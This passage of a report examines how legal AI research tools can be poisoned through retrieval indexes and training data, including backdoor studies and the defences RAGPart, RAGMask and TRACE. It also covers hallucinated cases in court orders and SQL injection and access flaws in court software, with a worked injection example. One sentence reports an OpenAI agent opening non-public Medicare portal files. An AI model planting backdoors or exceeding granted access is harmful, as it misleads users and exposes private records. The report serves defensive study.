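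Short queries give an attacker less to guess. NFCorpus queries average about 2.5 significant words, and two words were enough to get a planted document into the top ten results 85 per cent of the time. A letting company could easily predict all three words of a clerk's search for "eviction notice period".

The researchers did further damage by planting five documents for every SciFact query at once. Planted text took an average of 6.3 of the ten search results, and the share of queries with any relevant document among them fell to 41 per cent. Some planted documents appeared for queries they were not written for, so someone who published pages on every aspect of eviction might also distort answers about deposits or repairs.

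A single passage meant to match many questions does much worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens*, built such passages without access to the search program's inner workings. On Natural Questions, one passage reached the top 20 for none of the queries, and 50 passages together reached it for 5 per cent. On NFCorpus, 50 passages reached it for 44 per cent, perhaps because its queries are more alike. An index of housing law probably resembles NFCorpus more than Wikipedia in this respect.

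Sung and colleagues measured only search and did not have a model write answers. Their collections are tiny compared with a national database of case law, where many genuine documents would compete for the same places in the search results. They also did not try to disguise their planted documents.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also target a model's training data. Developers of large models may collect hundreds of billions of words from the web, and researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant far more documents.

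In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained 72 models in all.

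Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

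The implanted behaviour was very narrow. The model behaved normally unless someone supplied the trigger, and then it produced gibberish, which any clerk would notice and which would not help a party win a case. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the behaviours low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

250 documents may also be too few to teach a model a false notice period. The study's trigger phrase was rare, so the clean text contained little or nothing that contradicted the poisoned documents. A false claim that eviction requires 14 days' notice would compete with every accurate page on the subject, and the number of those pages grows with the training data. The study did not test a false fact of this kind.

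The team also tried two other behaviours. A model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, though further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. In fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, models learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

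Fine-tuning is the more realistic concern for a court, which is unlikely to train a large model from scratch but might adapt one to its own files. Parties wrote much of the text in those files, and a bank or landlord that brings hundreds of cases a year could put the same unusual phrase into 250 filings without attracting attention. Nobody has shown that this would give the litigant a useful backdoor. But such filings could end up in training data, since Brazil's National Council of Justice built its Codex archive partly to train the courts' models.

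Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tested this by putting poisoned documents into web text, training three models on it, and then teaching the models to operate a computer by typing commands, using only clean examples. The backdoors survived this later training. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, so the result fills one gap in the 2025 study but doesn't extend its findings to the much larger models that legal software companies usually rent.

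For a court that rents its model, the retrieval index is still the easier target. A planted document can affect answers as soon as it enters the index, whereas poisoned training data must be in place before the developer trains the model. The court can quickly delete a false article from its index, but it would have to ask the developer to repair or replace a poisoned model.

### Who can write to a legal index

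Anthropic argues that the main obstacle to poisoning training data is getting any chosen text into the dataset, and that the exact number of documents matters less. The same reasoning applies to a search index, where the risk depends on who can add or change documents. Legal offices may let more people do this than they realise.

The public web is the most open route for planting documents. Zou and colleagues mention fake news, attacker-controlled websites and malicious edits to Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues add forums and blogs. Restricting an index to statutes and judgments from official publishers closes this route, but it excludes the law firm newsletters, legal blogs and advice pages that are most likely to explain a recent amendment in plain language. If a research assistant searches the live web, an attacker can reach it without getting a document into its stored index.

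Opposing parties have the most dependable access, because a court must accept their filings and a law firm must store what the other side discloses. If the office indexes its old cases, a landlord's lawyer can add a sentence about the 14-day notice period to the collection by putting it in a footnote to a filing in a deposit dispute. The tenant in that dispute has no reason to challenge it, because notice is not at issue. A year later, the search may return the footnote in another tenant's eviction case, possibly without any sign that a landlord's lawyer wrote it.

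Unlike an anonymous web page, a document planted this way has a name on it, and the Brazilian fines show that judges are willing to punish manipulation. In those cases, however, the judges had found hidden text. A false statement of law in plain sight looks like a mistake or an optimistic reading of a statute.

A single change to a shared template can spread to many documents. If someone changes the notice period in a law firm's standard letter to 14 days, lawyers may copy the letter into 40 case files before anyone catches the change. A search may then return five passages that all give the period as 14 days and appear to come from five separate cases. One edit, whether deliberate or a typing error, would then have the same effect as the five texts that Zou and colleagues had to plant.

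Insiders face the fewest obstacles to planting a document. Zou and colleagues name them as a route into a company's private collection. In a law firm, the insider could be a lawyer, a secretary or a contractor who maintains the research database. Insiders know which questions their colleagues ask and what a genuine research note looks like. An outsider who steals an employee's password gains the same advantages, and one who finds a database flaw may be able to change indexed documents without an account.

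The research literature contains no documented attack on the index of a court, law firm or public agency, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools invented content for a substantial fraction of queries, so users already expect some wrong answers. A clerk who noticed the 14-day figure would probably correct the letter and blame the model, and the article would stay in the index.

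## Checking the sources that a legal index relies on

A false authority can enter a legal index without an attacker. Language models sometimes invent (or "hallucinate") court cases, and a few of these cases have passed from a lawyer's draft into an order that a judge signed. An index that imports such an order contains false law from a genuine official source.

### Fake cases in real court orders

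A woman in Georgia asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before the case went ahead. The court refused, relying on two cases that do not exist. On 30 June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and required a new hearing. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. In the lawyer's appeal brief, 11 of the 15 citations were to cases that do not exist or have nothing to do with the point. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum penalty, but did not determine who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

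Judges in many American state courts rely on lawyers to draft orders, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). In a later Georgia case, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, decided on 10 June 2026, the appeal court found that an order drafted by the plaintiffs' attorney misquoted real cases and relied on at least one hallucinated case (EDRM, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, 2026). Most trial orders never reach an appeal court, so nobody knows how many others contain fake cases.

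A judge can also put a fake case on the record while condemning it. In June 2023, Judge Castel sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, loaded the full text of the fake case and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with a picture and added disclaimers.

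By 5 June 2026, Lexis had put a warning about unverifiable citations on 889 decisions, and Westlaw on 797. Most of these decisions discuss somebody's misuse of AI and do not rely on the fake cases. Both databases leave fake citations in the text without a link, though they have occasionally linked a fake citation to a real case with the same citation.

### How a fake case returns as a search result

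Westlaw and Lexis show their warnings near the top of the page. A retrieval index splits a decision into passages, so the warning may stay with the first passage while a fake case on page 12 reaches the model without it. A copy downloaded from the court's website never had the publisher's warning. The *Shahid* opinion ends with an appendix of the lawyer's bad citations, which could look like a list of authorities if the index stores it as a separate passage.

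In the invented tenancy tribunal, a landlord's lawyer might submit a draft order that cites a hallucinated decision requiring tenants to always pay for cleaning. The tribunal signs the order and adds it to the index. A year later, a clerk searches for the law on cleaning costs, and the tool cites the order. The clerk follows the link and finds a genuine tribunal decision. If the tribunal repeats the rule in its next decision, later searches will find two official sources for it.

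There is little evidence so far that fake cases spread this way. UNC Law Library found that only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in an opinion about the danger of hallucinated cases. But such counts include only the fake cases that somebody has caught.

In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* (2025), judges of the Federal Court of Australia removed the name and citation of a case that they suspected a language model had invented. They did so to keep AI from spreading the false information, according to CAUL OER Collective's *Ethical and Professional Responsibility Considerations*. But a lawyer who meets the same fake case elsewhere cannot find the court's warning by searching for the case's name. An office that runs its own index can avoid this problem by keeping the name in the copy people read and removing it from the copy the model searches.

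### Deciding what enters the index

The most relevant official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Much of the guidance concerns training data, but it also covers the data a system uses in operation, and its basic rules suit a legal index.

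The agencies recommend using authoritative sources wherever possible. For a legal index, that means statutes from the government's publisher and judgments from the courts. This rule would keep out the letting company's false article about a 14-day notice period, but it would admit the Georgia orders, because judges signed them.

The import program has to check the citations inside each judgment. It should look up every cited case in an official list and require the name, court, date and reference all to match, since a fake name can be attached to a real reference. If the judgment quotes a case, the program can search that case for the quoted words. It cannot reliably tell whether the judgment misstates what a real case decided, so a lawyer has to read the case.

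New material should wait in quarantine, a storage area that searches cannot reach, until it passes these checks. The agencies advise against storing suspicious data at all, but a court must keep a party's filing even if it contains false law. The court can store the filing in the case file and leave it out of the shared index.

Documents from different clients or cases should also stay separate, so that a footnote in one landlord's filing cannot influence another tenant's case. Row-level security can enforce this separation in a database, but the search program has to apply it before ranking the results. If the program removes forbidden documents only after ranking, planted text from another case can still displace relevant documents. Separation makes old work harder to reuse, but a law firm can have someone review useful documents and copy them into a shared library.

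### Recording versions and legal status

For each document, the import program should record the source, the retrieval date and a cryptographic hash. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only log in which any change to an old entry can be detected. If someone later edits the stored file, its hash will no longer match the one in the log. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, so the defective order in *Shahid* would pass this check.

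Hashes also help against what the agencies call split-view poisoning. A dataset may consist of links to pages on other people's websites, and anyone who buys an expired web address can replace the page behind the link. The agencies estimate that effectively poisoning some large collections could cost as little as $60. An index that regularly downloads articles from old legal blogs has the same weakness. If a page's hash has changed, the program should quarantine the new version.

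Statutes change legitimately, so the program should store each version as a new entry with the dates it was in force. These dates must come from the official record of amendments, never from a claim in the text. When the clerk asks about a notice served in May, the tool can then select the version in force that month. The false article's claim about an amendment on 1 March does not affect this choice. The tool should also show when it last checked the official record, because the publisher may take time to add a genuine amendment.

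When a decision has been overruled, the index should record which point the later court rejected and link to that court's decision. An index that deleted every overruled case would lose decisions that are still good authority on other points. In *Shahid*, Watkins relied on two such decisions, which other courts had overruled, wholly or partly, "on other grounds". Courts rarely publish a list of the points that have been overruled, so most offices will have to get this information from a commercial citator, a service that tracks how later cases treat earlier ones.

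### Removing a bad source

Deleting a false document from its folder leaves copies of its passages in the index, along with the numbers that represent their meaning. Cached answers and saved summaries may also repeat the false law. The office should be able to delete all the copies and rebuild the index from approved originals. It also needs to record which passages the model received for each answer, so that it can find every letter that may have relied on the false document and warn the recipients.

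An office can rehearse removing a source by indexing a harmless test document that contains a made-up word. Staff then remove the document, rebuild the index, and search for the word, including in the logs, caches and saved summaries.

### RAGPart and RAGMask

Some offices will still want to search legal blogs or the wider web, which source control cannot fully check. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to make planted text harder to retrieve, both of which work before any text reaches the language model.

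RAGPart splits each document into fragments, for example five, and converts each fragment into a list of numbers. It averages every group of three lists, which gives ten versions of the document. It runs a separate search on each version and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. A phrase planted in one fragment has less effect because RAGPart averages that fragment with two clean ones.

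The researchers' analysis assumes that a group is harmful only if at least two of its three fragments contain planted text. If the attacker has altered two of the five fragments, three of the ten groups contain both:

1 × 3 = 3

If the attacker has altered three fragments, seven groups contain at least two of them:

(3 × 2) + 1 = 7

A majority vote among the ten searches should therefore reject the planted document in the first case, but may accept it in the second.

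RAGMask first retrieves more documents than the tool needs. It then hides a few words of a document at a time and measures how much the document's similarity to the question falls. If hiding certain words lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask removes those words and ranks the document again. Hiding a question copied into an otherwise irrelevant document would cause such a drop.

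The researchers tested both methods on Natural Questions and on FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial documents. For each question, they took three irrelevant documents and altered them so that a search would find them. The first attack, HotFlip, adds tokens chosen using access to the search model's inner workings. The second copies the question into the document and doesn't need that access. The third, AdvRAGgen, uses a trained language model to rewrite the document to match the question.

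The table averages the results over four search models. The attack rows give the percentage of searches that returned at least one planted document, and the other rows give the percentage of normal searches that returned at least one relevant document.

| Collection and measure | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, HotFlip | 44 | under 1 | 3 |
| Natural Questions, copied question | 71 | 1 | 6 |
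| Natural Questions, AdvRAGgen | 80 | 5 | 7 |
| Natural Questions, relevant document found | 74 | 49 | 61 |
| FiQA, HotFlip | 54 | under 1 | 1 |
| FiQA, copied question | 63 | under 1 | 3 |
| FiQA, AdvRAGgen | 90 | 9 | 6 |
| FiQA, relevant document found | 59 | 39 | 44 |

Both defences stopped most of the attacks, but they harmed normal searches much more than the paper's phrase "minimal drop" suggests. With RAGPart, about half of the normal searches on Natural Questions returned no relevant document, compared with about a quarter before. Missing the relevant statute that often would be hard to justify in a legal tool, given that nobody has documented an attack on a legal index. The researchers did not have a model write answers, so the effect on answer quality is unknown.

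RAGMask's effect on normal searches is harder to judge from these figures, because the paper lists a mask of one token for those searches and ten for the attacks. A separate test on FiQA used ten tokens for both. With a strict threshold, AdvRAGgen's success rate fell from 95 to 7 per cent, and the share of normal searches that found a relevant document fell from 74 to 66 per cent. A looser threshold kept that share at 73 per cent but let 28 per cent of the attacks through.

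A simpler defence removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It worked against many of the HotFlip documents, which contain strings of odd tokens. But the documents with copied questions and those rewritten by AdvRAGgen scored as more probable than the clean documents, so a filter strict enough to remove them would have removed the clean ones first.

RAGPart and RAGMask have a more basic limit for legal work because they assume that the planted document is irrelevant and needs added text to be found. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can stop a false statement that is naturally relevant, such as a page that says Mount Everest is in Spain. The letting company's article is naturally relevant too, because all of it concerns eviction notices. The methods could help against the legal attack the researchers mention, in which someone makes a document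 with an incorrect judgment appear in unrelated searches.

### Tracing the words that influence an answer

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for planted text after the search but before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the model's readiness to begin an answer with "Yes, the answer is:". If *x* is the list of numbers that represents a token, and *y* is that opening, the token's influence is

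‖∇ₓ log P(*y* | document)‖

This measures how sharply the probability of the opening would change if *x* changed slightly. It is evidence that the model is sensitive to the token, but it does not prove that the token would cause the final answer.

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps any phrase that recurs in enough documents. It then repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of the opening. If influential words again recur across several documents, TRACE raises an alarm.

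The tests use the attack from PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker plants five texts supporting the same false answer, and the tool retrieves five documents. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90 per cent of attacks in nearly every test across six small open models. False alarms stayed below 10 per cent overall, but at a different, stricter setting. At a compromise setting, tested in detail on three of the models, TRACE caught 88 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of clean searches.

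Chen and colleagues measured detection but not how often the model still gave the false answer. If a tool withheld every answer that TRACE flagged at the compromise setting, about 12 per cent of the attacks would still reach the model, and about one in eight clean searches would go unanswered. If one search in 1,000 were poisoned, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. The researchers therefore recommend using TRACE as a first screen, with a further check before anyone acts on an alarm.

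In a timing test, TRACE took only about one second per question on two of the three models, though about nine on the third. It also usually identified the attacker's chosen answer, so a clerk would know which claim to check. But it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of rented commercial models do not normally give customers. An office could run TRACE on a small open model instead, though the words that influence that model may not influence the one that writes the answers.

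TRACE can mistake agreement among accurate sources for an attack. In a test of 17 clean searches, each with at least three passages supporting the correct answer and each run on three models, it raised a false alarm in 20 of the 51 runs. In the eviction example, TRACE might flag "two months" as the attacker's answer because all four accurate sources give it. It could easily miss the planted article, since its tests don't cover single planted documents.

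### When one source should outweigh many

Other defences use agreement between sources as evidence that information is true. For data collected from the web, the NSA and its partners suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites.

This works when the sources are independent and the fact does not change. Suppose each of five sources has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

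10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9 per cent. If all five copied the same guide, the chance is still 10 per cent. The agencies recommend finding duplicates and near-duplicates in training data, and a legal index needs the same check, so that 40 letters from one faulty template do not count as 40 sources.

Removing duplicates does not help when the law changes. If parliament really had cut the notice period to 14 days, a majority vote among the older sources would still give two months. One decision by a country's highest court can also overturn a rule that dozens of lower courts have applied for years.

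A legal tool should therefore weight each source by who issued it, where it applies and when it was in force, using the official record for all three. Ordinary software can apply these rules before the model writes anything. The number of sources that agree should not override them.

A lone source that disagrees can still be useful. If one article reports an amendment that the official record does not show, the tool should answer from the official text and flag the conflict to the clerk, who can then look for the amending law. If the law exists, the office's copy of the statute is out of date. Otherwise, someone should remove the article from the index and find out how it got there.

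## SQL injection and access flaws in court and law-office software

A tool that selects the statute in force on a given day relies on a database of versions, dates and access rights. An attacker who can send commands to that database can change a date or open a sealed file without planting any document. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. But most of the published flaws in large court systems arose because the software did not check who was asking for a file.

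### How pasted-in text changes a command

Suppose the invented tenancy tribunal stores its cases in a table with a row for each case and columns for the case number, a party's name, the hearing date and whether the case is sealed. Members of the public can search the unsealed cases by name. A careless programmer builds the search command by pasting in whatever the visitor types:

```
SELECT case_number, hearing_date
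FROM cases
WHERE sealed = 0 AND party_name = '[what the visitor typed]'
```

A search for Smith works, but a search for O'Brien fails because the apostrophe ends the name after the O and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker who saw the resulting error message would learn that typed text can reach the command.

The attacker would end the name in the same way but continue with valid SQL. The textbook method is to add an alternative condition that every row meets, so that the database receives something equivalent to this:

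```
SELECT case_number, hearing_date
FROM cases
WHERE (sealed = 0 AND party_name = '')
   OR (a condition that is always true)
```

The database now returns every case, including sealed ones. The programmer's check for sealed cases is still in the command but no longer excludes anything. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* attributes such flaws to programs that build queries by joining text with user input.

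In a parameterised query, a question mark marks the place for the name:

```
SELECT case_number, hearing_date
FROM cases
WHERE sealed = 0 AND party_name = ?
```

The program sends the name separately from the SQL command, and the database uses it only as a value. If an attacker enters SQL code, the database searches for a party with that entire text as a name and finds no match. A search for O'Brien works correctly because the database treats the apostrophe as part of the name.

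Some programmers instead "escape" apostrophes, which means marking them so that the database reads them as ordinary characters. This is easier to get wrong because a case number usually has no quotation marks around it in a command, so an attacker who types into that field doesn't need an apostrophe. A parameterised query protects both quoted and unquoted fields, provided a programmer wrote the command in advance instead of having a language model write it.

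### Column names and stored text

Parameters can only replace values. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) warns that programmers cannot parameterise some parts of a query, such as table and column names. If a clerk can sort a list of cases by hearing date or by party, the program has to put a different column name in the query for each option. A programmer who inserts that name directly from the web page makes SQL injection possible again.

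An allow-list prevents SQL injection through the sort option on a page. When the page sends "date" or "party", the program adds the matching column name from its own code to the SQL command. If it receives anything else, it sorts by case number. The visitor's text never enters the command. MITRE's *MID 072*, part of a catalogue of security measures, describes the same technique.

Text that a database has stored safely can still cause an injection later. The software guide *[BEE-2012] SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* calls this second-order injection and describes it as the variant that developers most often miss. In the tribunal, the portal might use a parameterised query to save a landlord's company name, and a program that prepares the weekly hearing list might later paste that name into its own SQL command. The programmer may have trusted the name because it came from the tribunal's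 own database. Every SQL command therefore needs parameters for all its values, including those read from the database.

### Limited accounts and testing

A program logs in to its database with an account, and the account's permissions limit what an injected command can do. The secure-coding guide *CWE 89* recommends separate accounts for different tasks, such as one for reports that can only read and one for the main application that cannot delete. The tribunal's public search could use an account that can read only a list of unsealed cases, so the attack above would return only cases that anyone may see.

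The clerks' program needs broader permissions, so a limited account protects it less. If the program can change hearing dates, an injected command can change all of them. According to the guide, least privilege reduces the damage but does not remove the flaw.

Developers can look for the flaw by using a program to search the source code for commands built by joining text. Testers can also enter awkward values, starting with names like O'Brien, into every field on a copy of the system. They should investigate unexplained delays as well as error messages, because an attacker can extract data that never appears on the page. In this "blind" injection, the attacker asks the database yes-or-no questions and infers each answer from a change in the page or the time it takes to load. Seven such questions can identify one of 128 characters, so a program could read a 100-character address in about 700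 requests.

### Flaws in a free law-office package

The source-code website SourceCodester distributes Advocate Office Management System, a small program that stores a law office's records of clients, cases, hearings and fees. Several SQL injection flaws in version 1.0 are listed in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of software flaws.

A CVE entry lists a flaw's number, the affected product and version, and a brief description. The year in the number can be earlier than the year of publication. An entry shows that somebody reported a flaw, but not that anyone has used it in an attack or that the maker has fixed it.

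| Entry | Published | Affected page | Severity scores out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3621 | April 2024 | Registering a case | 4.7 and 7.2 |
| CVE-2025-2626 | March 2025 | Editing a case | 5.3, 6.3 and 9.8 |
| CVE-2025-67406 | July 2026 | Activating a case | 7.3 |

The registration page has 13 vulnerable fields, including the client's name, the opposing lawyer and the description of the case, according to the security company Intruder. On the activation page, the program pastes a case's ID from the web address straight into an SQL command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67406* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows that the published test of that flaw ran on a local copy of the program. GCVE's *CVE-2024-7640* (2024) lists another SQL injection flaw in a page for deleting records. The programmer seems to have made the same mistake throughout, so an office that repaired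 only the listed pages would probably leave others vulnerable.

We found no figures on how many law offices use the package. A reference in GCVE's *CVE-2025-2626* (2025) describes it as a free download, and GCVE lists programs for couriers, travel agencies and student records under the same developer's name. They look more like sample projects than products with a support team. CodeCanyon's *Advocate Plugins, Code & Scripts* showed 343 sales of a different, paid program with the same name, so an office that finds the name on a vulnerability list should check who made its copy. The free package's flaws are not evidence about the code of large court suppliers such as Tyler Technologies or Thomson Reuters.

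### Why severity scores differ

Most entries carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For flaws like these, version 3.1 adds a score for the possible damage to one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, then rounds the total up to one decimal place. Two organisations can apply this formula correctly to the same flaw and get different results.

The flaw database VulDB assumed that an attacker exploiting CVE-2025-2626 would need an ordinary login and could do limited damage, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assumed that the attacker would need no login and could do severe damage.

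| Scored by | Damage | Ease of attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | 3.4 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| NVD | 5.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 |

VulDB's score is 6.3, rounded up from about 6.21. Removing only the login requirement would have raised it to 7.3, while keeping that requirement and assuming severe damage would have raised it to 8.8. The assumption about damage therefore accounts for most of the gap. VulDB also scored the flaw 5.3 under version 4.0 of the scoring system, yet described it in writing as "critical".

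A law office could test the login assumption by requesting the editing page on a test copy without logging in. The damage depends on what the database holds, and an attacker who could read every client's file would severely damage a law firm. If the page requires a login, 8.8 is therefore a better estimate for such an office than either published score. An office that consulted only Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-2626* (2025) would see the 9.8 score but not the lower ones.

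INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3621* (2024) gives the 4.7 rating for the registration page. The 7.2 rating depends on another questionable assumption, that an attacker needs a highly privileged login. If an AI assistant or an honest secretary copies the opposing lawyer's name from a filing into the form, the person who wrote the filing could supply the hostile text without any login.

A high score also does not mean an attack is likely. GCVE's record includes a November 2026 forecast of about a 0.5 per cent chance that someone would exploit CVE-2025-2626 within 30 days.

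### Court systems that did not check who was asking

CISA's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting Web-Based Court Case and Document Management Systems*, an alert from 30 November 2023, lists nine CVE entries for court products from Catalis, Tyler Technologies and Henschen & Associates, and for an image server Tyler used. It also mentions software that some Florida counties had built themselves. Outsiders could open sensitive documents without logging in by changing identifiers and file names in web addresses.

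Suppose that the tribunal's website shows document 5012 at an address ending in that number. A visitor changes it to 5013, and the server sends a sealed medical report. The program may have used a perfectly good parameterised query:

```
SELECT file FROM documents WHERE document_id = ?
```

The visitor supplied an ordinary number and the database returned the document with that number. Nobody injected a command. The fault is that the program never checked whether this visitor was allowed to see the document, so the query also needs a condition on access:

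```
SELECT d.file
FROM documents d
JOIN permissions p ON p.document_id = d.document_id
WHERE d.document_id = ? AND p.user_id = ?
```

The server must take the user's identity from the login session. If it took both the user's identity and the document number from the web address, the visitor could change both. Long random document numbers would be harder to guess, but anyone who obtained a link could still open the file.

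Catalis's CMS360 had this kind of flaw, according to NVD. One Tyler product let outsiders log in as any user by changing values in the URL. Another might have stored backups where outsiders could reach them, and these could include database credentials, according to CVELogic's *tylertech CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List (13)*. Someone with those credentials and a connection to the database could bypass the website and its checks.

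Court record systems in some Florida counties relied on the visitor's browser to restrict access to documents. Only the server can enforce such a restriction, because visitors control their own browsers. In Lee County, visitors could see restricted documents by running a function already in the page's code, according to Government Technology's *Court record systems in five counties potentially expose sensitive legal filings*. In Monroe County, developers had left in a debugging command that paused the code, which allowed a visitor to change the security level.

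The security researcher Jason Parker found these flaws after a tip from someone whose reports to the courts had gone unanswered. SC Media's *US states' court record systems impacted by document-leaking vulnerabilities* reports at least eight affected systems in five states. The documents Parker could open included a sealed order giving children new names to protect them from an abusive parent (Lowrey, 2023, *Software Flaws Exposed Sealed Court Docs, Researcher Says*).

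Enterprise Security Tech's *Exposing the Exposed* reports that all three suppliers fixed the flaws, but only one of the five Florida counties that Parker notified, Sarasota, confirmed a fix. Catalis said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed confidential data. That is limited reassurance, because a request for someone else's document can look normal in a server's log.

One flaw in Tyler's software for magistrates' courts let outsiders upload, delete and view files. CISA rated its severity at only 5.3 because it assumed that an attacker could read some data but not change or delete any. NIST, the standards agency that runs the NVD, included the other effects, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-6354* (2023) gives its score as 9.4. The higher score suits a court better, since a judge may decide a case on whatever is in the file.

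### What has come to light since 2023

Similar exposures had occurred before the alert. A public website obtained non-public information on about 260,000 attorney ethics cases, and the State Bar of California blamed a flaw in its case-management portal, which used Tyler's Odyssey system, according to ABA Journal's *Thousands of confidential ethics and juvenile records are published online*.

Parker went on to find more, for a total of 19 platforms used by courts and governments, according to TechRadar's *US court software and systems have some worrying security flaws*. Flaws in Granicus's electronic filing product gave access to all case filings and let attackers tamper with user accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Data Exposed by Vulnerabilities in Software Used by US Government*. An attacker could also reset any password in GovQA, Granicus's system for public records requests.

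In November 2025, another researcher's findings about Tyler's jury-management portals became public. The portals identified jurors by consecutive numbers and did not limit login attempts, according to TechNadu's *Tyler Technologies Jury System Flaw Exposes Sensitive Personal Data in US States*. An attacker who guessed a number could see the juror's home address, employer, questionnaire answers and in some cases health information. Courts in several states, including California and Texas, used the software. Tyler confirmed the flaw 20 days after the report and said it had developed a fix, but did not say whether it could tell if anyone had exploited the flaw.

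Consecutive numbers make guessing fast. If a portal held 200,000 jurors and a program tried ten numbers a second, it could go through all of them in

200,000 ÷ 10 = 20,000 seconds

or about five and a half hours. A limit of ten attempts an hour would stretch this to more than two years. An attacker could get around that limit by using many internet addresses, so the portal should also require a secret that nobody can guess from the juror's number.

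Software can also do the looking: in June 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

Backups held by a supplier are another weak point. In March 2026, an intruder obtained files from C-Track, a Thomson Reuters case-management product used by courts in at least 12 US states, the US Virgin Islands and Ontario. The company discovered the intrusion on 30 June. C-Track's *Website Notification* warns that sealed information from some courts may have been affected. CBS News' *Minnesota Supreme Court information impacted by third-party data breach* reports that the user information stolen in Minnesota came from backup data the courts had given the supplier. The state's judicial branch ended Thomson Reuters' access to its information. Courts can limit their exposure by removing data the supplier does not need before sending a backup, and by requiring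 the supplier to delete the backup after use.

An intruder may not need any flaw in the case-management software. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Arizona court hack leads to theft of over 1 million American's data* that a breach of Arizona's courts affecting 1.3 million people began when someone clicked a link in an email. The US federal courts also suffered attacks on their case-management system in 2025. They have since brought forward its replacement by two to three years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026).

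### SQL injection in large court and government systems

Searches found no confirmed SQL injection flaw in a major court product. None of the 13 entries CVELogic lists for Tyler Technologies describes SQL injection. The closest is a 2013 entry about the company's tax software, in which an invalid search revealed information about a query's structure.

Such flaws may still exist, because the catalogue includes only flaws that someone has reported and published, and a supplier that runs its own servers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Thomson Reuters had not said how the intruder got into C-Track when Help Net Security's *Thomson Reuters reveals breach that exposed U.S. and Canadian court records* (2026) appeared, and no later explanation has been found.

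The security company FireCompass attributes a 2023 intrusion into the US Supreme Court's electronic filing system to SQL injection and session hijacking. No known official source confirms this account.

Other government software has also had SQL injection flaws. CISA's *VA-25-079-01* (2025) describes one in eTRAKiT.net, a public portal for permits and inspections. An outsider could run database queries without logging in, and potentially run commands on the server through the database's account. The CERT Coordination Center's *Sungard eTRAKiT3 may be vulnerable to SQL injection* (2016) describes a researcher's report of a similar problem in an earlier version. The two reports came more than eight years apart and concern different parts of the program, which is a reason to search all of a program's code after finding one such flaw.

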